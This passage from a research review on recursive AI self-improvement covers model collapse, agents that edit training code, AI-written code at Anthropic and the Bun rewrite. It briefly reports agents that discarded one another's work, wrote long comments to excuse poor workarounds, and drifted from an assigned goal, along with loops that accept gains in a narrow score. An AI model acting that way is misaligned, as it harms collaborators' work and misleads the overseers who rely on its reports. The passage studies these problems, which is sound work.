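Self-training can also make a model too confident overall while changing its knowledge far less, as *Temperature, Not Knowledge* found. Developers can correct overall confidence after training by rescaling the model's output scores. Choosing training data by the model's own confidence made the overconfidence worse, though only in a single run. Fu and colleagues, whom the paper cites, prove that a similar kind of selection prevents collapse under certain assumptions, so filtering by confidence is not always harmful.

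### Whether collapse is inherent

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) treat collapse as a basic limit on self-improvement. They argue that each round of training on generated text removes information about the original data, so even a system with a perfect model of itself would degrade. Chen and colleagues describe a mathematical argument by Hector Zenil that reaches a similar conclusion if the share of information from outside the loop shrinks towards zero. The best experimental support among these studies comes from Song and colleagues, who found that all four models declined under every filter.

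The opposing view is that collapse is an engineering fault. The best experimental support for this view is the comparison by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the remedy is simply to keep the real data and add the generated data to it. Chen and colleagues list other successes, including image generators that trained on their own pictures once researchers controlled the build-up of errors. One method improved a model's programming by training it on its own unchecked answers, after changing how randomly the model chose its words and excluding unlikely ones. This result is compatible with the decline that Song and colleagues found over five rounds, because excluding unlikely words may remove mistakes at first and useful variety later.

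The two sides mostly describe different loops. A model that learns only from its own output will lose information, but developers have little reason to build one. A grader that tests the model's code adds outside information with every test, and new problems and saved human text add more. Leaving aside the capacity limits that Wang, Dorchen and Jin derived, none of the arguments in this section shows that a loop with these inputs must collapse.

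Lin's experiments are the hardest for the engineering view to explain. The grader ran real tests and the problems came from a large fixed collection, so neither a biased evaluator nor a shortage of real problems explains the drops in score. Early stopping and GRPO recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests a fault in the training method, but a run that used both still ended at zero. The scores are noisy, so it is hard to say how serious the remaining problem is.

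Nobody knows how much outside information is enough. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models revised their own answers for ten rounds without retraining, and their revisions changed the answers less and less. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress. Retraining probably needs more checks, because an update can affect any of a model's abilities and a check protects only the ones it measures.

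## Research agents that edit training code

An AI system can also improve its successors by editing the code that trains them. That code sets the network's design, the training data and how much each training step changes the weights. In most experiments the agent trains a small separate model, so a bad edit ruins one experiment but doesn't damage the agent. The process becomes recursive only if developers use the improved code to train later agents.

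The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. The agent can edit one file, the training script of a small language model, and repeats four steps:

1. It changes the script, for example by raising the learning rate.
2. The script trains a new model for exactly five minutes.
3. The script measures the model's loss on validation text, in bits per byte. A lower figure means that the model predicts the text better.
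4. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous script.

Giving every experiment the same fixed time and scoring it on a single measure makes very different designs comparable, as Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* explains. The limit also caps the time lost to a failed experiment, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which uses a similar loop for medical AI, tells its agent to log a crashed experiment and move on if a few attempts at repair fail.

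In one run that Karpathy published, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that over a longer period the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that also helped a larger model. The agent had tested them on a 12-layer model. Together they cut the time a 24-layer model needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. In the formula for the pace of improvement, that is about 700 attempts, of which one in 35 worked and helped, with a mean gain of about 0.6%. At five minutes per attempt, each useful change took about three hours of computing.

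The number of attempts is easy to raise. Schmid reports that the company Prime Intellect ran the same kind of loop for 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline.

According to Fortune (2026), some critics said Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Those methods tend to choose changes by random variation or evolution, whereas a language model can read about an idea and write new code for it. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a similar public project. The agent added new connections between layers as well as adjusting settings, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours.

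### How many experiments fail

Coding errors were a serious problem for earlier research agents. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested a system running on GPT-4o that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of a small program that predicts film ratings. Five of its 12 experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors.

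Fixing every error would have produced at most 1.7 times as many completed experiments, and many of the completed ones were of little use. One was meant to save energy but used more computing resources, although its reported accuracy improved. A loop that selected changes only for accuracy would have accepted it.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent counts of how often such edits succeed or fail. Its agents improved three training programs under strict limits on time, file size or accuracy. Of 1,197 trials, 45 set a new best score and 592 were valid but did not beat the best score. The other 560 crashed, took too long, produced too large a file or missed the required accuracy.

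53% of the edits worked, and 7% of the working edits helped. If every edit had worked and the same share had helped, the agents would have found about 85 improvements instead of 45. Raising the share of working edits that helped from 7% to 14% would have had about the same effect.

The 53% is close to the AI Scientist's 58%, but the failures were different. Many of the 560 trials ran properly but broke one of the limits. For example, one promising change put the file 2,056 bytes over the limit of 16 million. The agents then found a way to save space, and a later version of the same idea set a new best score.

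Agents can use failures in this way only if they know about them. Ning and colleagues tested this on one of the three tasks, a small language model with ten minutes for training and ten for evaluation. Each setup below had 200 trials. "Specialists" means ten agents that each worked on a different part of the program, such as the optimizer. The shared record listed what agents had tried in earlier trials and the results.

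| Setup | Trials over the evaluation time limit | Improvements found | Total reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with shared record | 19.0% | 16 | 0.73% |
| Identical agents with shared record | 59.0% | 10 | 0.60% |
| Specialists without shared record | 61.5% | 3 | 0.33% |

Without the record, the specialists kept exceeding the same time limit, but these wasted trials explain only part of the difference. The identical agents exceeded the limit almost as often and still found ten improvements, compared with the specialists' three. The record therefore seems to have helped the agents choose better changes as well as avoid invalid ones, though each setup ran only once.

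Crashes waste computing time and can also hide good ideas. If half of all attempts crash for reasons unrelated to the idea, an agent that tries each idea once loses half of the good ones, while an agent that makes three independent attempts at each idea loses one in eight. Losing a good idea matters because most of the gain often comes from a few changes. On another of the three tasks, a single trial produced more than half of the total improvement.

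### Fewer helpful changes as the code improves

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks improving an image classifier, keeping or reverting one change at a time. The agent submitted about 150 training jobs, of which about 130 ran for at least five minutes. The jobs that failed within seconds of starting used almost no computing time.

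The agent kept 36% of its changes in the first stage, on the small image collection CIFAR-10. It kept 38% after gaining access to research papers and 32% after moving to a larger model and a harder collection, CIFAR-100. In the last stage, on the much larger ImageNet collection, it kept two of 18 changes, and those two raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%.

Even within the first stage, the share of changes the agent kept fell, from nine of the first 13 to six of the next 29. Its first change accounted for about 80% of the whole gain on CIFAR-10. The agent was still writing changes that ran, but it had used up the easy improvements. Similarly, Ning and colleagues started one of their tasks from the best publicly available program, and only 36 of 900 trials improved it.

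Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the slowdown to the keep-or-revert rule, which rejects a two-step change if the first step lowers the score. The agent always built on its current best design, never on a discarded one. After a bold change failed, it also made only small changes for several turns. An archive of past designs like the Darwin Gödel Machine's might help, since two ancestors of that system's best agent scored lower than their parents.

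After the agent gained access to research papers and permission to change code, the share of its experiments that changed code instead of only settings rose from 5% to 76%, and it began to make progress again. Several conditions changed at once in this single run, so it is unclear how much the papers contributed.

### Better editors

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The correctness checks are fixed in advance, so a faster version that fails them doesn't count. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

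Speed-ups multiply, so if each successful edit made the code 20% faster, a 3x speed-up would take about six edits and a 52x speed-up about 22, all of which would have to work together. The published figures don't show how many edits failed, but failures clearly didn't prevent a large gain.

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real training speed-up. The Decoder reports that people have cut the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, by a factor of 33 since May 2024. That took 82 recorded improvements, which each sped up training by a little over 4% on average. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

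Anthropic's test measures coding skill and the choice of experiments together. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to separate them in *TasteVal*. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight research tasks include choosing training data and training language models, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task.

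The main measure is how much computing the experiments need. If the expert reaches a score after 20 hours of GPU time and a model reaches it after 10, the model gets a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

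Better coding can't explain this trend, because the same model wrote the code throughout. Some of the gain could come from proposing experiments that are easier to implement. But most of it probably comes from choosing more useful experiments and learning more from each, which raises the pace even if the share of edits that break stays the same.

The leading models now reach a good result much sooner, but the models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, have improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts, those scores double about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

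### Lucky gains and gains that don't transfer

A keep-or-revert loop can also accept changes that do nothing, because training the same model twice gives slightly different losses. Suppose none of an agent's edits has any effect. The first edit has a one-in-two chance of beating the original score by luck, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. These chances add up to about four false improvements over 83 edits and about six over 700.

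In practice many edits do harm, so fewer succeed by luck. But in one of Karpathy's later runs, a new random seed and a warm-up setting, which had both looked helpful earlier, did not help again. A seed only changes the random choices made during training, so there was little reason to expect its benefit to last.

Repeating an experiment with different seeds would expose many of these cases. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts started by measuring how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. The instructions for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent suggested testing several seeds, but the agent never did so on its own initiative.

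A real gain can also depend on the test conditions. When The New Guard ran autoresearch on a smaller GPU, the starting model had 11.5 million parameters, compared with 50.3 million on an H100. In five minutes on the slower chip, extra training steps helped more than a larger model did. The larger model might have done better with a longer time limit.

Safdar and Saadeldin found settings whose effects reversed between stages. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points with the larger model on CIFAR-100. Turning off the random skipping of layers during training raised accuracy by 0.46 points at first but later lowered it by 0.60. The agent carried its old settings into the new stage and had to work out again which ones helped. It began retesting them only after a person told it to.

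The usual solution is to test many ideas on a small model and only the best ones on a larger model. If each test on the larger model takes two hours, testing all 700 of Karpathy's changes would take 1,400 hours, while testing only the best 20 would take 40. This method catches changes that help only the small model, but it misses changes that help only the larger one, such as Mixup, which would have failed the small test.

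Anthropic's automated research project shows that a large gain can transfer poorly. In April 2026, the company published an experiment in which Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its supervisor. The baseline was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, recovering half the gap would mean reaching 70%.

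Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined work. That is about ten times the hours two people work in an ordinary week, so the results aren't directly comparable. The agents' result is still strong, and they designed every experiment themselves. But the method they found didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones that matter for recursive self-improvement.

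Poor transfer is a more serious obstacle than crashes at a constant rate. A crash wastes an attempt, but when a gain doesn't transfer, even a successful experiment adds nothing to the next system. In Burtsev's model, a loop that loses too much of each gain in this way can't sustain itself. Karpathy's changes carried over to a model with twice as many layers, so poor transfer isn't inevitable, but production models are much larger still.

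### When the measure is too narrow

All these loops depend on a score chosen in advance. Ning and colleagues kept the scoring outside the code that the agents could edit, but a protected score can still leave out something important. Autoresearch measures how well a small model predicts text after five minutes of training, so a change that makes the model worse at following instructions could go unnoticed. In real research, there may be no agreed score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the hidden-score versions weren't given to the human experts, who might also have done worse without seeing the scoring method.

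An agent can also drift from its goal while every experiment runs normally. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes an agent that was supposed to reduce a model's memory use overnight but spent 12 hours investigating how few of the model's weights were needed to maintain performance. Reverting individual changes wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent was working on the wrong question.

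It is less clear whether these agents can produce new ideas that change a field. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little time for an invention to improve results, so this result doesn't settle Nathan Lambert's objection that the research AI can automate is too narrow.

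Choosing what to work on may be harder for models than choosing experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced people. Claude Fable 5 agreed with these people 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. In Anthropic's automated project, people chose the problem and the scoring method, so its 97% result is little evidence of how well the agents would have made those choices.

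## AI-written changes to an AI company's own software

In most published experiments, research agents improve small models that nobody goes on to use. Inside AI companies, models now write much of the code behind real products and research, including the work that leads to the next model. This is the closest thing today to full-scale self-modification. Unlike with the self-editing agents, though, people still set the goals, review changes before merging them into the shared codebase, and can undo them.

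Undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. If engineers don't notice a fault in training code until a model has finished training, they can restore the old code, but doing so won't repair the model or recover the computing time.

### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The true share may be a little higher, because the tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

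Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A model may use more lines for the same job, and some of the code is for side projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code would imply at least twice as much effective output per researcher if the new lines are as good and as compact as the old ones. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

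Staff also estimate large productivity gains from AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) surveyed technical staff, the median estimates were a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work.

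Timed experiments are a better guide to breakage because they count any time spent fixing the AI's mistakes before a task is done. METR (2026) found that early-2025 AI tools made open-source developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In a later study, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The real gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the later study may be the ones AI helps most.

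### Whether the code works

Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty and measures how often they succeed. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Another copy of Claude judged these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Because the judge and the agent come from the same family of models, they may miss the same errors, although Anthropic also reports that staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less often over the past year. More importantly, the measure doesn't cover what happens after a session ends, so a session still counts as a success if the change it produced slows down another service two weeks later.

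The number of failures may also have risen even as the success rate improved. The failure rate on these problems fell by a factor of about three, from 74% to 24%, so total failures still rose if engineers gave Claude more than about three times as many such problems over the same six months. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions, the share of merged changes that engineers later reverted, or the number of outages that AI-written code caused. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate the viability of Claude's changes or tell whether it is rising.

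Code can also work and still be hard to build on. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though the staff don't fully agree. If those employees are right, engineers and agents now have to maintain a large amount of weaker code from the earlier period.

### Review and repair

An automated reviewer, also a version of Claude, now reads each proposed change at Anthropic and looks for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. Anthropic doesn't report how many sound changes the reviewer flags by mistake. False alarms can be a serious drawback, and they made up most of the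 rejections that Ren and colleagues counted in their self-editing agent.

Catching a third of such bugs also wouldn't offset an eightfold increase in code. Suppose an engineer's code used to cause one incident a year. Eight times as much code, with as many serious bugs per line, would cause eight, and a reviewer that catches a third of the bugs would leave about five. To get back to one, Anthropic would have to prevent seven of the eight through better code, better tests or closer review. This estimate overstates the problem if much of the extra code is for side projects that can't take down the site.

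The alternative is to repair faults faster. If bugs arrive eight times as often but each takes an eighth of the time to fix, total repair time stays the same. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

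In these examples, repair sped up at least as much as code production. But Anthropic chose them because they were successes, and both involve faults that were easy to notice. Faster repair doesn't help with a silent regression until somebody finds it. One employee described "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why", which suggests that engineers can lose track of a system they no longer write themselves.

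Human review has already become a bottleneck, according to Anthropic. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If an engineer spends four hours writing a change and a colleague spends one hour reviewing it, writing the change instantly would make the process only five times faster. When changes are written faster than people can review them, the company can let changes wait, review each one less carefully or leave more of the review to AI. Waiting slows development, while the other two options may let more faults through.

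Reviewers also have to judge whether a change was worth making. Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. To test Claude's judgement, the company asked it what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A separate judge, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore help a researcher who has gone off course, but the test doesn't support letting it choose the direction of research.

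### Rewriting Bun

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has a much more detailed public record of what broke. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic acquired it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude Code to translate all 535,000 lines of its Zig code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Claude was therefore rewriting software that its own scaffold depends on.

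The work took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude. It cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the translated code called a library function to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

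Even with two reviewers per file, none of the code worked at first. The first day's commits added nearly 800,000 lines, so most of the remaining time probably went into making the code compile and pass its tests. When the full test suite first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 still failed, and after another day and a half every test passed on Linux. Sumner merged the new version once all the tests passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped. On Linux, those tests make about 1.4 million checks.

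No first draft of the whole program worked, so its viability would be zero if viability meant the share of first drafts that work. The project succeeded because the tests showed what was still wrong and Claude could fix it quickly.

The agents also interfered with one another's work. Within two minutes of the start of the main translation, several had run commands that put aside or discarded uncommitted work in the folder they all shared. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the code. Later, some agents began to write long comments to excuse poor workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Both remedies changed the instructions for the whole process, so they also prevented further mistakes of the same kind.

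#### What the tests missed

By early July, eight weeks after the merge, users and developers had found 19 regressions, and the team had fixed all of them. The merge added about a million lines, which works out to roughly one known regression per 53,000 lines.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. Rust removes the equivalent check from the version that users receive, so the file was never added, and in some projects pages stopped updating correctly when a developer changed the code. The debugging version kept the check and worked normally.

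Another regression occurred because Claude had set the size of a block of memory to 64 as a placeholder, where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, though a small test project would not have come close to it.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one, including memory leaks that had been hard to remove in Zig. Fixing 128 bugs and adding 19 is a net improvement if the bugs are about equally serious. But some of the 128 fixes came from further work after the translation, and the 19 include only the regressions that people had found by July.

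The blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars* says the rewrite is badly engineered and probably contains many more memory bugs. Its main complaint is that the code often switches off Rust's safety checks, which were the reason for the rewrite. By Sumner's count, about 4% of the Rust code is in such "unsafe" blocks. Most are a single line, and some are unavoidable because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries. The post also quotes a user who thinks the team should have replaced one component at a time and tested each for regressions. Sumner had considered this but decided it would require too much temporary code.

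Neither side can say how many faults remain. Since the merge, the team has completed 11 rounds of automated security review and run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times on generated inputs. That testing led to about 15 proposed fixes, and people review each one. Use in practice is also reassuring, since Claude Code switched to the new version on June 17 and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) looked for outside evidence of the switch and found an unreleased Bun version number inside an ordinary installation of Claude Code.

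The rewrite is strong evidence that a model can make a very large change to working software without leaving it broken. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the old program already defined the correct behaviour in almost every case. A change meant to make a model more capable has no such reference, and its effects may depend on training runs that are too expensive to repeat after every edit.

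### Has breakage cancelled out the gains?

If AI-written code did more harm than good, Anthropic's models should not be improving faster than before. METR tested whether they are, with unusual access to the company. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks there, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

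METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure best.

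The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

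This result depends heavily on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of public models alone would be consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Internal models' scores make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test those models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in progress, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI's contribution alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast as before.

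#### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than twice as much research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much more labour is needed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

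Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present figure at roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

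The tenfold figure is very uncertain, but it already accounts for time lost to broken code because it is based on the progress Anthropic actually made. If researchers lose a fifth of their extra output to failed changes and repairs, the increase before those losses would have to be about 12.5-fold to leave a tenfold one. In Cotra's model, limited computing power and harder problems are enough to explain why a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress, even without losses from broken code.

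#### The missing evidence on bottlenecks

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint about code review, since a bottleneck can slow work without stopping it from speeding up. But Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, along with key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress, to remove what it said was confidential information that could help other AI developers.

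Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not be conclusive. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

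The public evidence makes it unlikely that faults in AI-written code have so far cancelled out its benefits at Anthropic. Even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, is slightly above the old rate. The evidence doesn't show how much faster progress would have been with fewer faults.

The company's record so far also applies only to a process that involves people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this could change soon. If the company removes human review to relieve the bottleneck, its record will be a poorer guide to how many faults get through.

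## Does breakage grow faster than the ability to repair it?

The main cases so far, side by side:

| What changed | Editor | How often edits failed or did harm | Screening | Rollback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of 22 ordinary programs | Random changes | 63% failed to compile or failed a test | Test suite | Failed edits discarded | Programs still worked after 250 edits, few improvements |
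| Gödel machine: all its software | The machine itself | No measurements | Formal proof | None in the design | Theory only |
| STOP: the program that improves programs | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Mixtral | 22 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained less than 3% | Score on short tasks | None | Rose with GPT-4, fell with the others |
| Gödel Agent: its running code | GPT-4o | 14 of 100 runs ended worse | Tests after installing | Only if the model chose it | 28% to 64% on school maths |
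| Darwin Gödel Machine: its scaffold | The agent itself | 51% left no working agent | Coding tasks | Archive | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| The same scaffold | The original agent | 67% left no working agent | Coding tasks | Archive | 20% to 39% |
| ELITE: its scaffold | The agent itself | 5 of 10 rounds gave no update | Automatic checks | Old version kept | 60% to 86% on SWE-bench Pro |
| A small model's instructions | The same model | 23 of 27 working revisions scored no higher | None | Every revision began from the original | Average loss of 19 points |
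| EvolveMem: its memory system | A language model | Each revision broke 1% to 2% of questions | Score | Worse versions rejected | Early gains, then a plateau |
| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model | Training on its own programs | Five runs averaged less than half the starting score | None in the plain version | None in the plain version | 25% to 12%, or 22% with early stopping |
| autoresearch: a training script | A language-model agent | 68 of 83 changes not kept | Five-minute training run | Previous script restored | 11% less training time after about 700 trials |
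| Anthropic's own code | Claude, with engineers | 24% of open-ended sessions not clear successes | Human and AI review | Yes | Models improving about twice as fast |
| Bun: 535,000 lines | Claude, with one engineer | 19 known regressions | Full test suite and AI reviewers | Yes | In use, 128 old bugs fixed |

These rates can't be ranked, because each measures something different. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an edit that leaves the agent running but lowers its score by five points counts as a success. In autoresearch, a change that makes no difference counts as a failure. Anthropic's 24% includes sessions in which Claude finished the job after the user corrected it.

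### Cases that show a trend

Whether breakage slows self-improvement depends on how the breakage rate changes as the system improves, and most of these cases don't show that change. The counts for Gödel Agent, autoresearch and the Bun rewrite, for example, are each totals for a single period.

The clearest trend is in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs. When the original agent made every edit, He found that the share of new agents that worked fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, so producing the same number of working agents in the second half would have taken 1.8 times as many attempts. The share rose over the run when agents edited their own code.

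Leaving chance aside, the average revision in EvolveMem gained 2.7 points in the first half of a run and lost 0.4 points in the second. Once the average revision loses points, more attempts help only if the system can pick out the unusually good ones. The programming models that Lin trained on their own output also declined from one campaign to the next. A single run with Google's Gemma-3-4B peaked at 32.8% and ended at zero.

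The editor probably wasn't improving in these three declines. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent stayed the same, Lin's training rule was the same at every step, and EvolveMem's revisions presumably came from one language model throughout. Breakage became no more common when the editor did improve. This was so for the self-editing agents and at Anthropic, where the success rate on open-ended problems rose by 50 points in six months as newer models took over. The cases are few and their measures very different, but they suggest that breakage becomes more common mainly when a system grows faster than its editor improves.

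A falling rate of harmful edits isn't always a good sign. In Langdon's long genetic-programming runs, these edits became rare because almost every edit changed code that did nothing.

### Systems too complex to understand

A system that edits itself might become too complex for it to edit. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. As a system becomes more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so one that can analyse itself completely at first may lose that ability. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

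If this is right, viability could fall far faster than the number of attempts can rise. Suppose each new component makes an agent 10% more capable but doubles the intelligence it needs to understand itself. After ten components, the agent is 2.6 times as capable but needs 1,024 times as much intelligence to understand itself.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an editor must understand the whole system, since programmers rarely do. They divide large programs into parts with few connections, so that changing one part requires knowledge of only that part and its neighbours. In the Bun rewrite, each copy of Claude translated one file at a time, and the tests exposed most of the places where the parts didn't fit together. Training also improves large neural networks, though nobody understands them weight by weight. Complexity is still a danger when every part affects every other,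 as with the shared prompts in memory systems. But Yampolskiy presents exponential growth as a possibility and gives no measurements of it. The self-editing runs show no sign of it, though 80 edits to a small program are too few to rule it out.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) describes his 2015 paper as leaning towards the view that runaway self-improvement will happen.

The "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves sounds similar but concerns the difficulty of understanding natural systems. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they say that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. He thought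 its software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or something equivalent built from scratch, and that a detailed understanding was unlikely to come in time.

Developers have since made most of their progress by the third route, training models without a detailed theory of the brain. The more general claim, that discoveries get harder, has better support. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. In the formula for the pace of improvement, harder discoveries lower the share of edits that help or the size of each gain, so they can slow a loop even if no edit breaks anything.

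### Lambert's three frictions

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, applied the complexity brake to language models in March 2026. He expects models to become central to their own development, but with losses that keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. He calls this "lossy self-improvement" and gives three reasons for it:

- **Narrow research.** Agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together.
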